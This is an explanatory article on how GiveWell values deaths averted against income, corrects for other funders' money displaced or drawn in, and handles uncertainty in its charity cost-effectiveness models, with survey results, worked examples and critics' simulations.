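The donors did not compare deaths with income. For that comparison, GiveWell kept the ratio it had adopted in 2019, when it valued any death averted at 100 units. It scaled the new age weights so that the average values for malaria deaths under and over five, then 117 and 83, still had a mean of 100. The choice between a malaria programme and cash depends mainly on this ratio, on which the African survey had much more influence.

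### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

Before the survey, GiveWell used the median of its staff's personal views. In August 2019 that meant 47 units for averting the death of a child under five and 85 for averting the death of someone older. The staff knew the problem well but had little insight into the lives of the people the programmes serve, so GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in similar circumstances. During a project in 2018 and 2019, IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people living in extreme poverty.

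GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main kinds of question. In one, surveyors told respondents about an imaginary disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. On average, respondents were willing to pay about $204 to protect a young child. Dividing $204 by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives a value of about $41,000 per life.

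In the other, respondents chose between two programmes for their community. For example, one saved six children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Surveyors then raised the number of cash transfers. About 54% of respondents switched to the cash programme at some point, and 8% always chose cash. The remaining 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative offered $10 million in transfers.

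| Source | Death under five | Death at five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |

According to IDinsight's *Save a life or give cash*, respondents valued saving lives more, relative to income, than similar data from rich countries would predict. They also valued saving young children most, whereas GiveWell's staff had valued saving adults more.

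The exact numbers deserve less trust. Only about 34% of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, which is worse than guessing. IDinsight excluded from the medicine results the 38% or so who did not show a basic grasp of the maths, but the remaining answers still had an odd pattern. In an early pilot, people would pay only about twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective. If that held generally, asking about the stronger vaccine would produce a value of life one fifteenth as large as asking about the weaker one. Respondents may also have felt that choosing cash over a child's life would look callous. The figure of 318 also depends heavily on how the analyst treats people who refuse every trade, some of whom said that life was sacred and couldn't be compared with money.

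GiveWell relied more on the direction of these results than on their size. It roughly doubled its weight for averting a young child's death, to 100, still well below both survey figures. It reported that the new weights had no major effect on how it divided its funding in 2019.

### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025 GiveWell granted IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and test better ways of asking people about their preferences. IDinsight first conducted interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes the methods it tried. Respondents explained the questions back to surveyors to show they understood them. Surveyors gave them time to think and warned them that people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from how they would act.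 Other versions rewarded honest answers or asked respondents to predict what other people would choose.

None of this made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were broadly similar to those from 2019, and about a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh saving one more child. That is lower than 38%, but the pilots were small and in different areas. IDinsight concluded that the 2019 method of asking people what they would pay was still the best available.

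The repeat result makes it less likely that the refusals in 2019 came from a badly worded survey, but, as GiveWell had expected, it doesn't make the number any more precise. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell staff gave a 5% chance that the literature review would move the 116-to-1 ratio by more than half, and a 15% chance that a full survey would do so if GiveWell funded one.

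GiveWell does not appear to have changed its weights since 2020. Its moral weights page, last updated in July 2025, still gives the values from that year. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data and will also study the choices people make with their own money.

In mid-2025, GiveWell described a new funding threshold for programmes that raise incomes, because it sees its moral weights as a necessary tool and not an absolute truth. In September 2025 it set up a team to look for more such programmes, according to GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* (2026).

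### How a different weight reverses a ranking

Suppose a life-saving programme scores 10x and an income programme 7x. GiveWell's rule of thumb is that about a fifth of a life-saving programme's value comes from higher incomes later in life. If GiveWell doubled the value of income and left everything else alone, the two programmes would change places:

| | Life-saving programme | Income programme |
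|---|---|---|
| Value from deaths averted | 8x | 0 |
| Value from income | 2x | 7x |
| Total with current weights | 10x | 7x |
| Total with income worth twice as much | 8x + 4x = 12x | 14x |

These multiples use a fixed benchmark. If GiveWell also doubled the value of the benchmark, the scores would be 6x and 7x, and the income programme would still rank first.

With the same evidence about what each programme achieves, the ranking reverses once income is given 1.6 times its current weight, which is equivalent to valuing a death averted at about 63 units instead of 100. In 2019, GiveWell's staff valued averting a young child's death at 47 units, below that threshold, while both survey methods gave values well above it.

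### Objections to the weights

Critics complain that the formula for age gives 60% of the weight to wealthy donors' views and none directly to the views of the people GiveWell serves. GiveWell concedes that the donors had limited knowledge of recipients' lives and that most were men. It replies that such knowledge matters less for comparing ages than for comparing health with income, which it did not ask donors to do. The donors' age weights were also similar to those from staff and from years of life lost, so changing the shares would make little difference for most ages. The ratio between deaths and income is harder to defend. The survey clearly changed it, but GiveWell has no clear rationale for stopping at 100 and admits that its whole approach rests on "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments".

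It isn't obvious that GiveWell should adopt the survey's answers in full. If it took the refusals literally, no income programme could compete with one that saves a life. People in poor countries also tend to pay little for preventive medicine when they have the choice, which suggests a much lower weight on saving lives. But they may underestimate how well the medicine works, so GiveWell is cautious about that evidence too.

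GiveWell can value a death averted before any charity has averted one, and even a flawless delivery record would not help it choose between 47 and 143. To set a value, GiveWell needs a clearly defined outcome, such as the death of a child of a given age or a given rise in consumption for a given time. Contraception is harder to value because one of its main benefits may be greater autonomy, for which GiveWell has no standard weight. When IDinsight asked people in the 2025 pilots to trade a young woman's access to family planning for cash transfers, nearly all refused at any price.

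Some critics would measure everything by how satisfied people are with their lives. One unit, called a WELLBY, is a one-point rise on a ten-point life-satisfaction scale for one person for a year. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses this approach to compare averting the death of a child under five with doubling someone's consumption for a year. Averting the death is worth 154 times as much if death is bad because of all the future wellbeing it takes away, but only 33 times as much if death is less bad for a very young child, who has a weaker psychological connection to that future. In the example above, the life-saving programme would stay ahead at 154 and fall behind at 33, so measuring wellbeing still requires a judgement about how bad a young child's death is.

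GiveWell tried the approach in 2023 on StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy. It estimated that $1,000 produced 17 WELLBYs through StrongMinds and 70 through mosquito nets. It still thinks the method deserves more study. In *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, GiveWell acknowledges that its weights are not the only reasonable ones, and it offers a spreadsheet in which donors can enter their own.

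### The cash benchmark and the value of cash

GiveWell once defined "1x" as the value per dollar of the main programme of the charity GiveDirectly, which sends poor African households about $1,000 each by mobile phone. It put that value at about 0.003 units. In November 2024, GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* raised the estimate to between 2.6 and 3.8 times the old one, depending on the country, although the programme had not changed.

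For Rwanda, the middle case, GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) gives these figures for a donation of $1 million:

| Benefit | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Higher consumption for recipients | 5,736 |
| Higher consumption for people nearby | 3,630 |
| Child deaths averted | 837 |
| Other benefits and downsides | 818 |
| Total | 11,021, or 3.3x |

The gains to neighbours account for the largest part of the increase. GiveWell used to deduct 5% for harm to neighbours, but it now adds a benefit to them equal to 60% to 70% of the recipients' gains. The change is largely due to a trial by Egger and colleagues that gave cash to 10,500 households in western Kenya. Each dollar produced about $2.50 of economic activity, and prices rose by only 0.1%.

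Taken at face value, the trial implies that the neighbours' gains were about 1.8 times as large as the recipients'. GiveWell counted about half of this effect for Kenya and less elsewhere, because the estimate was imprecise, four other studies of GiveDirectly had found no benefit to neighbours or slight harm, and the trial took place in an unusually dense area where traders could easily meet the extra demand. GiveDirectly points out that the trial's researchers expect larger effects in remote places, the opposite of GiveWell's assumption. GiveWell calls its discounts speculative. Its old figure for the effect on neighbours seems to have had the wrong sign.

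The same researchers reported a 46% fall in deaths of children under five. GiveWell halved this because the results were preliminary and nobody could explain so large an effect. The discount hardly matters, because each transfer costs about $1,200 to deliver and many households have no young children. Even with the full 46% fall, saving a life would cost about $100,000.

GiveWell also concluded that recipients outside Kenya were poorer than it had assumed, so the same cash is worth more to them. Two years earlier, McGuire and colleagues had argued that recipients were 70% richer than GiveWell assumed, and that this should lower the programme's value by 38%.

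GiveWell kept its benchmark at the old value when it raised its estimate of cash. Raising the benchmark to match would have cut a health programme's score from 10x to about 3x, even though the programme did just as much good. In November 2025, GiveWell redefined the benchmark as the value per dollar of doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices (GiveWell 2026). This definition leaves out effects on health and on neighbours. The result is still about 0.003 units per dollar, or roughly $300 per unit, and GiveWell chose the method partly because it preserved the old number. The benchmark is therefore a fixed reference value, and GiveDirectly's programme scores three to four times as high.

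GiveDirectly argues that even the higher score may be too low, because measures of consumption and health miss benefits such as better mental health and education for the next generation. GiveWell is concerned about consistency. It counts neighbours' gains from cash, but when it published the new estimate, it had not worked out whether health programmes that raise incomes should get similar credit.

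In 2024 GiveWell said the programmes it funded were at least twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's. Since May 2026 its general threshold has been 6x, which is only about 1.6 times its estimate of 3.8x for cash in Malawi. If GiveWell doubled the value it assigns to income, a life-saving programme at 6x would rise to 7.2x and cash in Malawi to about 7x.

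## What other funders would have done

Once GiveWell has put a programme's benefits on one scale, it can estimate what each dollar spent on the programme achieves. A particular donor's dollar may have a quite different effect. If the Global Fund would have bought the same nets, the dollar only frees some of the Global Fund's money for other uses. GiveWell calls this funging, from "fungibility". If the dollar leads a government to help deliver the nets, it draws extra resources into the programme, which GiveWell calls leverage. The dollar achieves less than the average if earlier donors have paid for nets in the places with the most malaria. A programme's room for more funding is how much more money it could use at about its estimated cost-effectiveness.

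All three concern who pays for a campaign. GiveWell allows separately for families who would have found a net without one.

### When a grant displaces other money

GiveWell's correction for funging is a weighted average of two outcomes:

adjusted value = (1 − p)V + pc

V is the programme's value per dollar, p is the chance that others would have paid for it, and c is the value per dollar of what they fund instead. If V is 10x, p is 40% and c is 2x, the adjusted value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8x, a cut of 32%.

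The cut equals p × (1 − c ÷ V), so it depends on how good the alternative is as well as on p. If the other funders' next project were also worth 10x, displacing their money would cause no cut.

GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) applies this correction to the malaria medicine programme in Burkina Faso. Before the correction, GiveWell valued the programme at 0.105 units per dollar, or about 31x. It estimated a 50% chance that the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI) would replace its money, and it valued their alternative projects at 0.015 units per dollar, or about 4.4x. The average of the two values is 0.06 units per dollar, 43% below the initial value, which gives the final score of 18x.

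The chance that another funder would have paid instead varies widely between places. GiveWell's 2024 blog post *The fungibility question* puts it at 20% for the medicine in the Nigerian state of Sokoto and 65% in Togo. The programme scored about 30x in Sokoto and 11x in Togo. Working backwards with the same value for displaced money gives scores of about 36x and 23x before the correction. If Togo's chance had also been 20%, the programme there would have scored a little over 19x.

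A reader of the post asked whether GiveWell treats displaced money as wasted. He thought doing so would make little difference if the programme were ten times better than the alternative, but a malaria funder's next project might be nearly as good as its best one. GiveWell replied that it values displaced money at about 4.5x for the Global Fund and 2x for Gavi, the international vaccine funder. In Burkina Faso, valuing displaced money at zero would lower the score from 18x to about 15x. If the alternative were half as good as the medicine, the score would rise to about 23x. GiveWell says it has spent much less time on valuing displaced money than on its main models.

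### When a grant draws money in

In 2011 the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, told GiveWell that another charity, World Vision, had donated a supply of SCI's more expensive drug. New donors had to pay only for delivery, so SCI reasoned that each dollar bought more than a dollar's worth of treatment. AMF, the net charity, bought nets and required its partners to find the money to deliver them, so AMF's donors and its partners could each regard the other's contribution as free.

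GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* gives an extreme example of this logic. A charity could ask 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others gave too, and then tell every donor that their dollar had raised $50 million. GiveWell also suspected that some donors who believed they were drawing in other funders' money were really saving those funders money. World Vision might have paid for delivery itself if it had not expected others to do so. GiveWell thought this was more likely when the claimed leverage was high, because a funder who has paid $9 of every $10 would probably pay the last dollar too. It therefore counted all costs equally, whoever paid them, and tried to value donated goods at their market price.

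In 2018, GiveWell explained why it had changed its method, using an imaginary example. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The first row below shows the claim that GiveWell rejected in 2011, and the other rows show GiveWell's methods over time.

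| Treatment of the government's $5,000 | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it as free | $5,000 | 1,000 | $5.00 |
| Count it in full (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of it (2014–2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Leave it out, but subtract the 250 lives (since late 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

If the charity treats the government's money as free, it claims credit for all 1,000 lives and ignores the 250 that the government would have saved anyway. The government could just as easily call the pills free and claim the same 1,000 lives. The current method shows what the charity's $5,000 changes:

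value per dollar = (value of the whole programme − value of what others' money would have done) ÷ the charity's spending

Attracting money from other funders is therefore useful only if they would have spent it less well. If the government would have saved 1,000 lives without the charity, the charity would have achieved nothing.

The new method raised the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities most. Governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs of SCI's programmes, and SCI looked twice as cost-effective as it had when GiveWell counted all costs equally. AMF looked 20% less cost-effective, because GiveWell expected it to displace some money from other funders.

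SCI's gain depended on a guess about what governments would otherwise do with their money. In 2018 GiveWell valued that alternative spending at about 75% of the value of the same amount given as cash through GiveDirectly. For Burkina Faso, GiveWell later used 0.005 units of value per dollar, about 1.5 times its cash benchmark, based on a "very rough best guess" that 80% of the resources would go to other health programmes.

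In GiveWell's current models, leverage appears as a small deduction, such as the 0.19% in the Uganda net model, because GiveWell has already counted the benefit. It leaves governments' help in kind, such as staff time, out of the cost of a programme, which makes the programme look cheaper. It then subtracts what that help would have achieved elsewhere. In Burkina Faso, every $1 million that Malaria Consortium spends comes with about $118,000 of government help, which would have produced about 600 units of value elsewhere. GiveWell subtracts only half of this, or 300 units (about 0.3% of the programme's value), because there is a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for the campaign and the government would have helped anyway.

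Money can also move within a charity. GiveWell takes 5% off Malaria Consortium's result because a grant for the medicine may free the charity's own funds and fundraising effort for other work. Malaria Consortium once could have applied for money for the medicine but applied for money for a different programme instead, because the medicine was relatively well funded.

Sanjay Joshi of SoGive argued in GiveWell's contest for critics that GiveWell should set this deduction separately for each charity instead of using 5% or zero. GiveWell had used zero for SCI, reasoning that it ran a single programme, but SCI had also begun to work on water and sanitation. A 10% deduction lowered SCI's score from 13.5x to 11.7x. Joshi chose 10% because it is the geometric mean of 1% and 100%, so his figure is also largely a guess.

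### How GiveWell estimates what others would do

In its December 2023 models, GiveWell put the chance that others would replace its money at 20% to 60% for nets, which lowered their value by about 15% to 40%. For malaria medicine in and around the Sahel, the chance was 10% to 65% and the cut 7% to 51%. Individual grants show how much the deduction varies:

| Programme and place | Deduction for displaced money |
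|---|---|
| Malaria medicine, Burkina Faso | 43% |
| Nets, Uganda | 32% |
| Malaria medicine, grant for Karamoja (Uganda) and Nampula (Mozambique) | 19% |
| Nets, Ondo state (Nigeria) | 11% |

The last two figures come from GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique* and *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025*.

GiveWell estimates these probabilities by studying funding gaps and talking to people who know the budgets. In Burkina Faso, funders had fully covered the medicine since at least 2019, and the Global Fund had once moved money into the programme from elsewhere. Both facts suggested that another funder would fill a gap. But the Global Fund's malaria budget seemed to have stopped growing while the need for money was rising, so GiveWell settled on a probability of 50%.

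GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewal in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad, and Togo* explains that, in Nigeria, Malaria Consortium used GiveWell's money in states outside the Global Fund's assigned area, where the Global Fund was unlikely to fund the work. GiveWell has also consulted specialists about funding gaps in individual countries, including the chief technical adviser of the African Leaders Malaria Alliance, whose account appears in GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Melanie Renshaw, August 6, 2019* (2019).

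The best places to fund are often the ones that other funders would choose too. GiveWell (2025) saw a moderately high risk of displacing the Global Fund in Nampula because the province is Mozambique's highest priority for the medicine. Where funders agree on priorities, places with a high V also tend to have a high p, so a ranking that ignores displacement will overstate the advantage of the most obvious places.

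Another reader of the 2024 post asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% for Sokoto and not 1% or 80%, and whether it was pulling the numbers "out of a hat". GiveWell agreed the numbers were subjective guesses, but said it needs a single best guess to make a decision and publishes ranges elsewhere. The guess greatly affects the score. If nothing else changed, Burkina Faso would score about 28x with a chance of 10%, the lowest GiveWell uses for the medicine, and about 14x with a chance of 65%, the highest.

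GiveWell can't check these guesses by reviewing its own grants, because nobody can observe what the Global Fund would have done without them. It can learn something from campaigns that it or a charity considered but did not fund. When GiveWell set its 2018 deduction for nets, it used evidence that other funders had later paid for some of the distributions AMF had passed over.

Even close calls are an imperfect guide. An evaluator is more likely to turn down a campaign if it expects someone else to pay, so other funders may support these campaigns more often than they would replace the grants GiveWell makes. Their money may also arrive late, leaving children unprotected in the meantime. GiveWell had still not studied its close calls systematically by December 2025, when it rated its progress on understanding other funders at 5 out of 10.

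The formula also leaves out how other funders' spending might change over many years. If GiveWell keeps paying for a campaign, other funders may come to rely on it and budget for something else. If a programme succeeds, a government might instead take over the cost. GiveWell has considered both possibilities but did not include either in the models described here.

### The outside review

In May 2024 GiveWell paid the Center for Global Development, a research institute, $197,000 to find out why other funders had not already paid for such cheap and effective programmes. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development — Research on why other funders don't fund* (2024), the economist Justin Sandefur would lead interviews with health officials and large funders about all four Top Charities. One question was why neither the government of Guinea nor the aid agencies there had already given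 everyone a net.

Sandefur (2024) proposed several possible explanations in *The life (only) you can save*, including disputes about the facts, different standards of evidence, bureaucracy, politics and a lack of capacity to deliver. These explanations have different implications for p. If health ministries doubt that the programmes work as well as GiveWell thinks, they probably wouldn't replace its money. If ministries leave gaps because they expect GiveWell to fill them, they might replace it.

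GiveWell worried that officials would not speak frankly and that its own funding of the study might bias the results. The report was due by February 2025, but the Center does not appear to have published any findings. Sandefur left that year for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, according to its staff profile *Justin Sandefur*. GiveWell's December 2025 progress report mentions the review but gives no results.

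### The aid cuts of 2025

Early in 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid, which made GiveWell's assumptions about the largest funders less certain. In April GiveWell discussed forecasts that the cuts would reach about half of all US aid. Cuts on that scale should lower p, because other funders would have less money to fill gaps. But the freeze might end, and a grant made hurriedly to replace US funding would then displace it.

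GiveWell dealt with this partly by making grants it could recover. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* describes about $3.2 million in recoverable grants and reallocated funds to prepare malaria medicine campaigns in six countries, which PMI had been due to pay for. GiveWell has said that under such grants, the charities return any unused money if US funding resumes during the preparations. US funding resumed in time for the campaigns everywhere except Cameroon, where GiveWell made a further grant.

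Recovering the money raises c, because GiveWell can spend it again. Suppose that, in the earlier example, GiveWell gets the whole dollar back whenever another funder pays, and spends it on a grant at its 2025 threshold of 8x. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2x, instead of 6.8x. The real gain is smaller because some of the money has usually been spent by then. With the clause, a wrong guess about p also matters much less.

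Teryn Maddox, GiveWell's director of research, said in a podcast from GiveWell (2025) that most of the US money for life-saving programmes had returned by December 2025. She thought future global health aid might be anywhere from 50% to 100% of its earlier level. The US and national governments had mostly protected the malaria work that GiveWell would have chosen itself. The chance that other funders would rescue the best malaria programmes therefore seems to have stayed fairly high, even while total aid was uncertain.

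HIV may be different. GiveWell had done little work on HIV because the US spent about $6 billion a year on it and seemed to cover most of the cost-effective work. The US has since signalled that groups at high risk, such as sex workers and men who have sex with men, are a lower priority. That could leave valuable programmes without a funder.

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million to deliver the 4.4 million nets it had conditionally promised to the Congolese province of Ituri, because it did not believe any other funder would pay. By May 2026 GiveWell was looking for other high-burden areas where the cuts might have worsened the shortage of nets.

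GiveWell postponed most of its research on displacement in 2025 to concentrate on the cuts. This was understandable, since funders' past behaviour had become a poor guide to what they would do next, but it left the new guesses with little systematic evidence to support them.

### What the next dollar buys

Even if no other funder reacts, a charity's average cost-effectiveness can be a poor guide to the value of the next dollar. Suppose a charity could spend $1 million in each of three districts, where its work is worth 20x, 12x and 5x. The average is about 12x, but once donors have funded the first two districts, the next dollar is worth 5x.

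GiveWell makes a small downward correction for this in its model of malaria medicine. If a country can't afford to treat every eligible child, its government may leave out areas with less malaria, and extra money would then go to those areas. The correction is 15% in Burkina Faso, 5% in Togo and zero in Nigeria, where GiveWell already uses a separate malaria estimate for each state.

The same reasoning explains why GiveWell did not raise its threshold sharply after the aid cuts. Maddox estimated that even if the US had directed its $12 billion to $15 billion a year perfectly, only 5% to 10% of it could have met GiveWell's standard. The US did not direct it perfectly, since Thailand received about 20 times as much US malaria funding as Nigeria per young child who died of malaria. Losing an average dollar of US aid therefore does not create a funding opportunity as good as GiveWell's average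 grant. GiveWell expected to spend about $50 million in response to the cuts in 2025, and perhaps more than $100 million in 2026.

GiveWell's threshold has fallen as its funding has grown. It is now 6x, down from 10x for most programmes and 8x for Top Charities in 2024. Coefficient Giving expected its 2026 funding to bring GiveWell's least cost-effective grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own minimum standard.

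Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argues that donors should stop asking whether a charity is "full". In his view, the $276 million net grant fully funded AMF's work in the DRC at about 16x, but AMF's next project might score 12x, which would still be twice GiveWell's threshold. Lewars advises wealthy donors and manages a competing fund, so he has an interest in where they give.

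Donors can also displace one another. About $58 million of that grant came from GiveWell's Top Charities Fund, and the rest came from its other funds and Coefficient Giving. If those more flexible sources would have covered the whole grant anyway, a gift to the Top Charities Fund freed money for GiveWell's next-best grant. Then p in the formula is close to 1 and c is about 6x, so a donor who gave because nets score 16x may have added only 6x.

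## Single best guesses and ranges of uncertainty

A donor who sees only a single result, such as 18x for malaria medicine in Burkina Faso, can't tell which inputs matter most or how likely the programme is to fall below GiveWell's threshold.

Several entrants in GiveWell's 2022 contest for critics urged it to replace its single numbers with ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which has four steps:

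1. The analyst gives each input a range of possible values and decides how likely each value is.
2. A computer picks one value for each input at random.
3. It calculates the model's result with those values and records it.
4. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

The average of the recorded results is the new estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. If a quarter of the results are below 7x, 7x is the 25th percentile.

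### When single numbers give the right average

Multiplying the averages of the inputs gives the correct average for their product if the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing one would not change the analyst's guess about another. Each input must be entered as its average, not its middle or most likely value. Suppose two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Each averages 4, and their product averages 16. An analyst who entered the middle value for both would get 4. A contributor to a 2022 online discussion, *Why does GiveWell not provide lower and upper estimates...*, thought this mistake was common.

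A different problem is that dividing by the average of an uncertain cost understates the average number of children reached per dollar. Suppose it is equally likely to cost $20 or $40 to reach a child. Dividing one dollar by the average cost of $30 gives 0.0333 children per dollar. But a dollar reaches 0.05 children at the lower cost and 0.025 at the higher one, so the true average is 0.0375, or 12.5% more. To get that answer from a single cost, the analyst would have to enter $26.67.

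Correlated inputs can shift the average in either direction. For example, malaria in a district might kill either 4 or 8 in every 1,000 children, and either 40% or 80% of children might sleep under nets. Multiplying the averages gives 3.6 deaths among children with nets for every 1,000 children in the district, before allowing for the nets' effect. If families use nets more when malaria is worse, so that the two high values always occur together, the true average is 4.0. If the high value of one always occurs with the low value of the other, it is 3.2.

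These errors may be small in practice. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2022), Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours rebuilding GiveWell's models of five charities as simulations, and the average results changed only slightly. So the case for simulation depends mostly on what a funder can learn from the ranges.

### A range for nets in Uganda

In December 2023 GiveWell accepted part of the critics' argument. It said it would add 25th and 75th percentiles for the most important inputs and run simple simulations for some programmes, including the Top Charities. It also planned to keep its models in spreadsheets so that people who can't program could still follow them.

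GiveWell's example was the earlier version of its Uganda net model, which gave a result of 18x instead of 15.5x. The first three columns below are GiveWell's. The last column shows the 18x rescaled for a change in only that row's input, a method called one-way sensitivity analysis.

| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Result over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child covered | $22 | $18 to $30 | 22x to 13x |
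| Years of effective protection | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 14x to 21x |
| Yearly death rate linked to malaria | 0.6% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 9x to 27x |
| Reduction in those deaths under a net | 51% | 45% to 58% | 16x to 20x |
| Added value from deaths averted at five and over | 15% | 10% to 25% | 18x to 19x |
| Added value from higher later income | 71% | 37% to 102% | 15x to 21x |
| Other benefits and downsides | +38% | +26% to +51% | 16x to 20x |
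| Factors specific to the charity | −4% | −10% to 0% | 17x to 19x |
| Other funders' money displaced | −33% | −58% to −14% | 11x to 23x |
| **All inputs varied together (GiveWell's simulation)** | **18x** | **7x to 27x** | |

The effect of nets has the strongest evidence and adds little to the uncertainty. The death rate and the behaviour of other funders add far more. On these numbers, better counts of child deaths would narrow the range more than another trial of nets would.

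The final range covers only the middle half of the possibilities. GiveWell thought there was a one in four chance that the true value was below 7x, and the same chance that it was above 27x.

Without a simulation, an analyst might calculate one estimate from all the unfavourable inputs and another from all the favourable ones. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *Incorporating and visualizing uncertainty in cost effectiveness analyses*, describe this as a common first step. For Uganda it would give a range of about 2x to 77x, which is much too wide because all nine inputs are very unlikely to be unfavourable at once. If they are independent, the chance that every one falls in its worst quarter is about 1 in 260,000.

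GiveWell sets the percentiles by judgment. A trial's published margin of error covers only random variation, not doubts about the study's design, and most inputs have no such margin. For example, nobody can calculate a margin of error for the probability that the Global Fund would have paid for a campaign.

GiveWell also hopes that setting ranges will prompt its researchers to check whether a best guess is really an average. The Ugandan result is worth checking. If its possible values followed a lognormal curve, a lopsided shape that Nolan and colleagues used for many inputs, percentiles of 7x and 27x would imply a middle value of about 14x and an average of about 23x. GiveWell's best guess of 18x matches neither, though it might fit a different curve.

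### What the critics' simulations found

Nolan (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, simulated GiveWell's model of cash transfers and found that doubling one person's consumption for a year cost $469 on average, with a 95% range of $131 to $1,185. Nolan guessed the ranges for many of the model's inputs.

Nolan found two incompatible assumptions about income by reading GiveWell's model closely while rebuilding it, not from the random draws. GiveWell counted every doubling of a person's consumption as equally valuable, but its discount for future income used a formula in which a second doubling is worth only about two thirds as much as the first. Using that formula throughout raised the value of cash by 11%.

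Alex Bates (Froolow online), who models cost-effectiveness for a large drug company, recommended trying simpler checks, such as threshold analysis, before a full simulation. Threshold analysis calculates how far an input would have to move to change a decision. Bates's *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models* (2022) applies it to a mistake in GiveWell's model. GiveWell assumed that preventing two malaria deaths also prevented one death from another cause, a ratio of 0.5, but mistakenly left this out for AMF. Bates calculated that AMF would overtake the top-ranked charity, Sightsavers, only if the ratio were above 1.44. GiveWell thought the highest plausible value was 1.0, so the mistake had not changed which charity came first. But it had lowered AMF's score, which matters to a funder with a fixed cost-effectiveness threshold.

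Bates then varied the inputs one at a time, by 5%, 20% or 50% depending on how well known each seemed. Varying the value judgments, such as how to weigh income against years of life, changed the ranking more than varying factual estimates, such as how well nets work.

A charity can be a very good choice even if it is rarely the most cost-effective one. In a simulation of 500 runs, Sightsavers' deworming programme and Helen Keller Intl each came first in about a third. Malaria Consortium had a good average but came first in only about 5%, because AMF also benefited in runs where malaria was deadlier than expected and usually stayed slightly ahead.

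Bates warned readers not to act on these results, because the ranges were guesses and an analyst can partly choose the outcome by setting them. For example, Sightsavers led when Bates used single numbers, but AMF and Helen Keller Intl had higher averages in the simulation. Bates suspected the ranking changed because the range for the discount rate, 0% to 6%, was not centred on the best guess of 4%.

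Nolan and colleagues used their simulations to estimate how much a funder should spend on research. Suppose one charity is certainly worth 10x and another is equally likely to be worth 5x or 14x. Without research, the funder chooses the first and gets 10x. If research revealed the second charity's true value, the funder would choose it when it was worth 14x and the first charity otherwise, getting 12x on average. It could spend up to a sixth of its budget on that research and still get at least 10x overall.

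For the five GiveWell charities, Nolan and colleagues put this limit at 11.3% of the budget. They suggested spending about a tenth of that, or 1.1%, because real research never removes all doubt. They thought 11.3% was probably too high because they had simulated each charity separately, so the same run could value a child's life more for one charity than for another. This created differences between the charities that can't exist.

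### Whether to penalise uncertainty

Noah Haber's *GiveWell's uncertainty problem* (2022), which shared first prize in the contest, argues that ranking programmes by a best guess favours those with uncertain evidence. Haber wanted GiveWell to change its decisions as well as its spreadsheets. Haber was concerned about the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimates to be too high. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) traces the curse to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

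Haber proposed simulating each programme and judging it by a low percentile, such as the 20th. A programme would then pass only if it had at least an 80% chance of beating the threshold.

Haber's rule can reject the programme with the higher expected value. Suppose one programme is certainly worth 9x, while another is equally likely to be worth 2x, 6x, 12x, 20x or 30x. The second averages 14x, but the rule favours the first. A funder that makes more than a hundred grants a year can take such risks, because good and bad luck will largely cancel out. They cancel less when many grants depend on the same trials or the same estimates of malaria deaths, as GiveWell's do.

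GiveWell's main objection to the rule of using a low percentile was that it would count the same doubt twice. For deworming, GiveWell has already cut a 10% gain in income to 1.3% to account for doubt. If 1.3% is the average of the values it finds plausible, the rule would penalise deworming again. GiveWell therefore still ranks programmes by its best guess.

That reasoning is sound for inputs that GiveWell has adjusted carefully, but it doesn't protect against errors in inputs taken at face value, such as the insecticide resistance figures for Chad and Nigeria. GiveWell admitted that it had not checked every assumption in its Top Charity models. Haber's rule would not reliably catch those errors either, because an analyst who trusts a bad number too much will probably also give it too narrow a range.

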